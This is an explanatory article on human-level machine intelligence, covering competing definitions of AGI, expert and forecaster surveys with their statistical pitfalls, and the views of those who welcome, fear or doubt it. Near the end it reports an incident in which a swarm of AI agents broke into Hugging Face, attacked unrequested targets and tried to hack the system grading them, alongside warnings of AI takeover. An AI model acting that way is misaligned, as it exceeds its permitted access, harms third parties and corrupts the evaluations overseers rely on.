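# Human-level machine intelligence as a goal and a forecast: who expects it, why they say so, and how to judge the claims

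## What is claimed when people speak of human-level machine intelligence

Human-level machine intelligence generally means artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, from arithmetic and translation to running a project or learning an unfamiliar trade. The industry usually calls it artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, describes how the idea went in about ten years from far-fetched speculation to a target that many of the largest AI organisations hope to reach within the next decade.

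Some people in the AI industry think human-level machine intelligence already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". There is no generally accepted test for AGI, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares the model's results with tests that researchers have proposed, points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

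### Four different claims

Someone who argues for human-level AI may mean that it is possible in principle, likely by some date, inevitable, or worth pursuing. People often conflate these claims and treat evidence for one as evidence for all.

People may claim that human-level AI is possible, likely by some date, inevitable or desirable, and accepting one of these claims does not commit a person to the next. An engineer may think it possible because she believes that the brain is a physical system and that a machine could therefore do whatever a brain does. She may still reject every forecast for this century because she expects the work to take five hundred years. If new results persuade her that it is likely by 2060, she can still deny that it is inevitable, because a war, a treaty or a collapse in funding could stop the work. If she later decides that nothing will stop it, that gives her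 no reason to want it, just as most people think death is inevitable but do not work towards it.

If human-level AI is inevitable, then it is also possible, and likely by some date. But showing that it is possible or likely does not show that it is inevitable. No forecast can settle whether it is worth pursuing, because that depends on what it would do to people and on what they value.

Real opinion divides along the same lines. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with good records, whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Someone with that view thinks AGI is likely but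 not inevitable. Researchers are split almost evenly on whether to hurry. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 675 respondents answered a question about which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. Of these, 38% chose a faster pace, 35% a slower one and 27% the current one.

The confusion can also go the other way, when people let what they want shape what they think can happen. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a "Heads in the Sand" objection, held by people who think that thinking machines would be too dreadful and so hope and believe that they cannot exist. He thought it called for consolation more than refutation. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry, sees a newer version of this confusion in the argument that if one company does not build AGI, another will,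 which makes a commercial plan sound inevitable.

### The main definitions

The two definitions used longest in surveys come from the AI Impacts questionnaires. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put them to 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply" than people who do it for a living. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that meets the HLMI standard should also meet, or nearly meet, the FAOL standard. Yet the researchers' forecasts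 put FAOL almost seventy years later.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves open how much work counts as "most", which could mean just over half, and whether the "humans" are average workers or the best in the trade. LEAP's definition is much tighter. It requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, a system that does an hour of the analyst's work for $250 meets LEAP's cost condition but fails the one in HLMI.

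Other researchers compare the machine with a person, without reference to the economy. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It scores systems on ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, taken from a standard psychological theory of human abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the scores as 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, with serious gaps in long-term memory.

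Superintelligence goes beyond all of these. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition as an intellect significantly superior to humanity in all practical and relevant domains, including scientific creativity and social skill. For Genewein and colleagues, it would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Transformative AI is instead defined by its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often translate that into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

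| Term | What the AI must do | Human standard | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, unaided | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", level not stated | None |
| AGI (LEAP) | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | At most five times human labour |
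| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Most cognitive tasks | Median human | None |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Better than large groups of experts | None |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution | None | None |

Superintelligence demands the most ability, since the machine has to outperform whole organisations of experts. Among the definitions of human-level AI, HLMI is the hardest to meet because it covers "every" task, including physical ones. A machine falls short if people still do even one task better, or equally well for less money. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues expected installing the electrical wiring in a new house to be among the last of 39 milestones AI would reach. A system that could prove theorems and manage a company would still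 fall short of HLMI if it couldn't do physical work cheaply and reliably. It would meet LEAP's definition, provided it did well enough in the other office jobs.

Some people use an undemanding definition of AGI and think it arrived years ago. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general, because a user could ask them for almost anything. On this reading, which Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig defended in a 2023 essay, a system can be AGI without doing any particular job well. Surveys also differ in how they define "high-level machine intelligence". An older survey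 by Vincent Müller and Bostrom used the term for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a far weaker condition than doing every task better and more cheaply.

A single company can use several definitions. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and does not mention economic value. According to press reports cited by the AI Now Institute, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term" (CBS News, *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) nonetheless keeps AGI in the company's mission statement without defining it, and he also writes of "superintelligence" and "truly general AI". An investor, a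 regulator and an employee could therefore form different expectations from the claim "we are close to AGI", depending on which definition each has in mind.

### From the laboratory to a changed society

Even when the definition is fixed, a forecast date can refer to any of three events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is used in widely adopted products and workflows; and when productivity, jobs or national security measurably change. In their example, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both could be right.

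There is already a gap between the models laboratories have and the ones customers can use. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AGI Society reports OpenAI's account that the proof came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the model available to customers, and that the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. It is harder to say how long the later steps take. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old lags will hold. But the ChatGPT figure measures how quickly people tried a product, whereas much of the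 delay with electricity came after factories had installed motors, while owners worked out how to rearrange the factories around them.

The definitions fall at different points along this path. HLMI and FAOL concern capability only, and the survey questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, so a model that a company keeps to itself does not count, however capable it is. Transformative AI does not exist until society has changed. A review by Sarma and colleagues, largely drafted by language models, says in its summary that FAOL requires economic deployment, although the survey wording rules that out. Grace and colleagues think some of their own respondents may have misread the question in the same way. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time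 they thought they had.

### How the goal took shape

Turing, writing before the field had a name, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. He replaced it with the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He argued that a machine could play well because digital computers are universal, meaning that one computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program can mimic any other machine of its general kind. Whatever one thinks of the test, his forecast is a model of how to state one. He kept it separate from this argument and marked it as conjecture. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, some six thousand times that of the Manchester machine of his day, would play so well that an average interrogator would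 have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

The name "artificial intelligence" came five years later, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). They proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, which is very nearly the present agenda. For the summer itself, they promised only a significant advance on one or more of these problems.

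The field later narrowed its aims, and the dominant approach became the expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules within one small area of knowledge. By the AI winter of the 1990s, a slump in funding and confidence, the original ambition had become an embarrassment. Ben Goertzel, one of the few who held on to it, told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". The AI Now Institute dates the term AGI, meaning machines that would work across many domains, to 1997 and describes it as a counterpoint to expert systems. The people who embraced the term did not expect progress to stop at the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

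Companies took up the term in the 2010s, after the field had largely moved from hand-written rules to deep learning, in which networks learn from data. OpenAI made AGI its mission in its 2018 charter. The AI Now Institute says the term later became a marketing tool, which is one of several objections to AGI as a goal. More recently, some companies have named a more ambitious goal, superintelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Altman increasingly prefers to name it as the aim, and Microsoft calls its own version "Humanist Superintelligence". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), a report by the German technology site heise, finds that Altman's principles deal less with a future AGI and more with who holds power over AI now. Opponents have also begun to refer to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, called in late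 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Questions to put to any such claim

To judge a claim about human-level AI, a reader needs to know which definition the speaker is using and whether they mean that it is possible, likely, inevitable or worth pursuing. The reader also needs to know how sure the speaker is, preferably as a probability, and whether any date given is for a laboratory result, a product or a change in society. The claim "AGI has arrived" includes only a date. The LEAP forecast has a definition, a deadline of 2100 and a probability of 80%, but its panellists were forecasting that a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could happen before the machine is built or some years after.

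## How many researchers expect it, and by when

In October 2023, AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047 (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI). Others, picked at random from the same group, gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2116 (full automation of labor, or FAOL). The survey was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. Each date combines many researchers' answers and depends on who was asked, how the question was worded and how the answers were combined. Some of those choices move the date by decades.

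### From answers to a date

Grace and colleagues started from everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, five conferences and a journal. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about its dangers would have no special reason to accept. AI Impacts first offered a $50 reward to about 1,000 randomly chosen people and no reward to another 1,000. The reward brought in more replies, so AI Impacts then offered it to everyone. 2,778 people answered at least one question, 15% of those with a working address. Each saw a random selection of the questions, so the HLMI date is based on 1,714 answers and the FAOL date on 774.

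Every forecast consists of three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for FAOL). Someone with settled beliefs should give the same forecast either way. If she thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years, she should answer "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance and "50%" when asked about 20 years.

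Before combining the answers, Grace and colleagues threw out incomplete ones, and any in which the probability fell as the years went by. That is impossible, because a milestone that researchers reach by 2033 is one they have also reached by 2043. They entered "never" as 100 million years. They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are a family of smooth curves that rise from 0% today towards 100% in the far future, with one number setting the shape of the curve and another stretching it along the time axis. If a respondent gives probability pᵢ for year tᵢ, and the curve gives F(tᵢ), the best fit is the pair of numbers that makes

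(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible. The fitted curve supplies a probability for every year, including years that nobody asked about.

Finally, Grace and colleagues averaged the curves by taking the mean of all the individual probabilities for each calendar year. The headline date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%. It is the median of the combined distribution, but it may differ from the middle researcher's estimate. If three people give 95%, 20% and 5% for the same year, the mean is 40%, but the middle answer is 20%.

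### What the researchers answered

The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When the same questions were asked a year earlier, the dates were 2029 and 2060. For FAOL, respondents gave a 10% chance by 2037, and the 50% date moved from 2164 to 2116.

Forecasts had moved much less between earlier surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent's date for an even chance of meeting a weaker standard than HLMI fell between 2040 and 2050. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, gave 2061 for HLMI, and a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues gave 2060 for a similar target. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the fourteen months during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

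The wider pool of respondents in 2023 does not explain the jump, because researchers from the two conferences that AI Impacts had used in 2022 gave much the same answers as everyone else. But for the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, the forecast dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their forecasts for human-level machine intelligence far more than their forecasts for individual tasks, which is odd if the overall forecast depends on the task forecasts.

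A combined date also does not show how many researchers hold each opinion. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers, which are more useful for this. Of the researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years, half thought HLMI at least 50% likely within 40 years (by 2063). About 15% of this group put the chance at 95% or more, and another 15% put it at 10% or less. Those who gave years for fixed probabilities expected HLMI sooner. Half of them put the 50% date within 20 years, and 85% put it within 50. Researchers were more doubtful about FAOL, and half of those who gave probabilities thought it no more than 10% likely within 50 years.

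### The effect of wording

Respondents were randomly assigned one of two versions of the question, so the difference between the two halves must come almost entirely from the wording. The version with fixed probabilities gave a 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, and the version with fixed years gave one 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found an effect in the same direction. Grace and colleagues combine both versions in their published date, which is a reasonable compromise, but it does not show which version is closer to what the researchers believe, and they may have no settled belief. The shift since 2022 is bigger than the wording effect in one respect, because even the later of the two 2023 answers was nearer than the combined 2022 answer, which was 37 years away.

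The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to explain. The two standards are nearly the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart, and they were more than sixty years apart in 2016 and 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so individual researchers did not necessarily contradict themselves, but their views as a group are inconsistent.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but differences in the questionnaire may explain some of it. Only the people who forecast HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the FAOL answers may allow for wars and collapses that the HLMI answers leave out. That could account for some delay, though hardly for seven decades. Also, before giving a date for FAOL, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected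 to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of the hardest case will probably give a later date for all cases. The HLMI question refers to "every task", which is abstract and brings no particular difficulty to mind. If this is right, the HLMI date may be too early because people overlooked the hard tasks, or the FAOL date may be too late because they dwelt on one of them.

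Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty at the same speed. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, closer to the 24 for HLMI than the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covers only one research area, and the last area to reach human level could take far longer than the typical one.

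### The effect of averaging

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to see how much the statistical choices mattered, including the choice of curve. The original gamma curves have two adjustable numbers, so they can pass through two of a respondent's points but generally not all three. In more than 15% of cases the fit was extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance by a date 150 years off, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three points exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed.

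The method of averaging matters much more. A minority with extreme views can shift the mean a lot, but has little effect on the median, which is the middle forecast. For the near future, most respondents give very low probabilities and a few give high ones, so the mean is above the median and gives earlier dates at the early end of the forecast. For the distant future, a minority who still think the machine unlikely pull the mean down. As a result, the combined FAOL forecast under the original method does not reach 80% until 2843. For 2080 and 2100, individual FAOL forecasts cluster near zero and near certainty, so their average is far from what almost every respondent predicted.

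| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for FAOL is Adamczewski's figure for the original method. The published one is 2116.)

Another way to combine probabilities, which many statisticians recommend, is the geometric mean of the odds. It gives more weight to extreme opinions than the ordinary mean does. Suppose one expert gives 10% and another gives 1%. If the second expert changes to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. This method doesn't work for this survey, however, because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% makes the whole result 0%.

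The last row of the table is Adamczewski's own preferred summary, and it depends on two debatable decisions. He chose the median partly for convenience, and he rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as very low. He also pooled HLMI and FAOL with equal weight because he considers them two wordings of one question. If respondents took them for different events, 2073 is not a forecast for either one. He defends pooling on practical grounds, arguing that readers will remember a single number however the results are reported, and that they currently choose it themselves. Of seven academic papers he found that quoted either date, six gave only HLMI. Quoting only the HLMI date, 2047, leaves out the much later FAOL date, 2116.

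His firmest recommendation is to show how far the researchers disagree. The narrow band around the combined curve in the published graphs shows only how precisely a large sample estimates the average, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. For automation of all tasks or jobs by 2048, the middle half of the individual forecasts ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance.

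### Who answers, and who does not

Surveys this large rarely get a response rate above 15%. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect around 10%. It matters more whether the 85% who did not respond think differently. To investigate this, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list.

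Most of these differences had no clear connection with forecasts of HLMI. The exception is that researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others did. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, so a perfectly representative sample would probably give a slightly earlier date.

Only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts and worriers can't have supplied most of the responses. But this also means that most of the dates come from people who had never studied the question closely.

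Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has objected that many of the survey's questions approach AI from the standpoint of people who already fear an existential catastrophe. Katja Grace, replying to criticisms of this kind in *FAQ* (2025), points out that half the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction, and that 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Few sceptics, then, can have quit in protest partway through. Her reply is weaker against the charge that a questionnaire can steer the people who stay, since a change of wording changed the forecast dates. Grace regards the forecasts as rough estimates, and defends collecting them because policy rests on somebody's guess about the future in any case.

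### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts contacts new authors for each survey, whereas LEAP, the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, surveys the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its white paper, describes 339 experts, whose answers the institute compares with those of superforecasters and the general public. Panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with about 16 minutes for the AI Impacts questionnaire, and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers.

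The superforecasters became known for forecasting geopolitical events. Most qualified through an earlier forecasting tournament, and the rest through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a permanent online competition. Psychologists have found that their advantage persists over several years of geopolitical questions. Nobody knows whether it carries over to a technology that may be decades away, because no forecaster has a track record on questions that take that long to settle.

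The panel's AGI dates come from its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts gave AGI an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expects a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Panellists gave 2050 as the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, assuming it arrives before 2100 at all. They see a 20% chance that it doesn't. The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is the chance that it arrives before 2100 multiplied by the chance that, if so, it arrives by 2050. This is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40% rather than 50%.

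| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 gives 2057 or 2058. The conditional chance may reach 62.5% slightly earlier, because its rise is slowing. It takes 11 years to go from 25% to 50% and 15 years to go from 50% to 75%. For the superforecasters, the same multiplication gives 40% by 2047.

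This is only an approximation, because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. For example, three panellists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 100%, and their conditional chances for 2050 might be 20%, 50% and 90% in some order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. If the panellists' conditional chances are 90%, 20% and 50% respectively, their overall forecasts are 54%, 16% and 50%, with a median of 50%. If the conditional chances are instead 50%, 20% and 90%, the overall forecasts are 30%, 16% and 90%, with a median of 30%. A proper calculation would multiply each person's two answers and then take the median.

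The LEAP panel's converted even-odds date is about ten years later than the 2023 survey's 2047. This is surprising, because LEAP's AGI is an easier target than HLMI and the panel answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. Part of the reason may be that survey respondents were told to ignore major disruptions to science when forecasting HLMI, and that LEAP's AGI has to be on sale. The panellists may also be more cautious, or may answer more carefully because they spend longer on the question.

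A further complication is that the question is about the panel's own future opinion. The institute words some questions this way so that it can score the answers later, and the method has caused trouble before. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal examined a 2025 question about whether progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the institute had asked the experts to forecast what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030.

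The chance of rapid progress can differ a good deal from the chance that the panel votes for it, as titotal shows with an example. Suppose someone believes that rapid progress is 23% likely, that the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, and that the panel would wrongly see rapid progress 20% of the time when there was none. The chance that the panel votes for "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question. The institute corrected the report's wording but defended the approach, because it makes forecasts checkable and because a prediction about the group depends less on one stubborn member's opinions.

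For AGI before 2100, the distortion would probably run the other way. A panellist who answers 80%, and thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, must believe that AGI is 87.5% likely, since 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8. The effect on that figure is likely to be small, because the panel would have most of a century to correct a mistake. The effect on the dates could be larger, because experts may argue for years over whether a system has met the standard.

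### How expectations have moved since 2025

In Wave 8, the institute for the first time repeated a question from the panel's first survey, which shows whether the same people have changed their minds. The question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

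Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. These shifts are modest, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The level that superforecasters most often thought most likely changed more visibly, from a technology of the decade in 2025 to a technology of the century in 2026. Experts now give a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They therefore see about a one-in-three chance that within fourteen years AI will matter at least as much as farming did, but they place the likely arrival of AGI well after that. They evidently think AI can transform society without meeting LEAP's standard for AGI.

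All these figures predate the results of autumn 2026, including the Navier–Stokes proof. The panel has since turned to other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the tenth survey, covers what would follow from slow or rapid progress. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace promised the results soon, but they don't appear to have been published. The largest survey of when researchers expect human-level AI is therefore more than three years old.

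Forecasts on prediction platforms change faster. Metaculus is a public website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. The median forecast for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2039 in 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, and April 2030 in February 2025. A year later, the median was April 2033. By late July 2026, with roughly 1,900 forecasters, it was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. A separate question on a "weakly general" system had a median of September 2027.

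That range ends before 2039, the LEAP experts' first quartile. Much of the gap comes from the definition. Metaculus uses a fixed list of criteria, including a two-hour Turing test and the assembly of a model car, and a system could meet them all while remaining worse than good professionals at many jobs. The forecasters are also self-selected, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to take part. The median moved three years later and back again within eighteen months, so it is a poor guide to the exact month or even the year.

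Experts may well give earlier dates in the next round of surveys. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and superforecasters even more so. But forecasters can underestimate the next year's models and still be right that the last few tasks in every profession will take decades to automate.

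## Who hopes for it, who fears it and who doubts it

People who expect human-level AI at about the same time can disagree about whether to welcome it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make today's models possible, both think AI is advancing very fast. Amodei wants companies to keep building it, but more slowly, while Bengio wants them to stop making it more capable. Other researchers dispute the forecast. Some doubt that current methods will lead to human-level AI, some expect society to change slowly whatever the machines can do, and some think the idea of human-level AI is confused.

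Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, trace the disagreement about dates to three questions: whether scaling (using more computing power and data with broadly the same methods) will be enough to reach AGI, how fast such a system would spread through the economy, and how fast AI would keep improving after it matched people. The table gives the usual answers of five groups, though members of the same group differ on details.

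| Position | Is scaling enough? | How fast will use spread? | How fast will AI improve past the human level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect it soon and welcome it (Amodei, Altman) | Yes, or nearly | Fast | Fast, unless developers hold the pace down |
| Expect it and fear it (Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Soares) | Possibly, and other methods would be as dangerous | Less important, because the danger could begin inside a laboratory | Perhaps too fast for people to correct mistakes |
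| Doubt current methods (LeCun, Marcus) | No | Uncertain | Too early to ask |
| Expect slow social change (Narayanan, Kapoor) | Perhaps | Over decades | Less important, because society would still adapt slowly |
| Reject the idea (Bender, Gebru) | No, because fluent text is not understanding | Existing systems already do harm | The question makes little sense |

Those who hope for human-level machine intelligence and those who fear it disagree mostly about whether people could control a machine smarter than they are, which none of the three questions covers.

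### Hope and fear about the same forecast

Amodei set out his hopes in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, because systems good at coding and research would help to produce their successors. He argued that medicine advances slowly partly because there are too few brilliant researchers, and that AI could supply millions more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if he is right about the cures, delaying AI would mean more deaths like that one.

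Altman makes a similar case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with Greg Brockman in November 2026. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI because AI already speeds up scientific discovery and helps researchers find treatments.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and is much more worried than Amodei, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei comes closest to an argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and on how societies govern them. He also thinks a careful company can lead others to be more careful. When recruits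 tell a rival that they turned it down because of a safety practice at Anthropic, the rival becomes much more interested in that practice.

But this shows only that people can reduce the danger, not that competing companies will reduce it enough. Being in the lead gives Anthropic more influence over its competitors, though Amodei concedes that it also speeds up the whole field.

Both men became more cautious during 2026. In September Amodei asked the industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that can act on their own, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance.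 Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman backed the call to slow down, and OpenAI reports that it paused training of its most capable models that month for safety and security work. By the end of November, Altman was proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which he called this "not a natural position for me" and wrote that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more.

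Neither man wants to stop AI development. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, while others thought it didn't go nearly far enough.

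Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and left Google in 2023, thinks even a modest chance of catastrophe justifies alarm. According to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he told The Guardian in October 2026 that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that there will be no second chance if AI takes over. The comparison conveys how large a 10% risk is, but it is imperfect because a passenger can wait for another bus and Hinton doesn't think humanity has that option.

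Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), on an interview from the same month, reports Hinton's view that AI will not stop and that people should not refuse it, because it is already too valuable in science, medicine and education. He wants developers to prove that a frontier model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. He thinks there may be only one or two years left to prepare. He is still alarmed by the technology, and Kennedy's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026) reports that he described the systems as "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.

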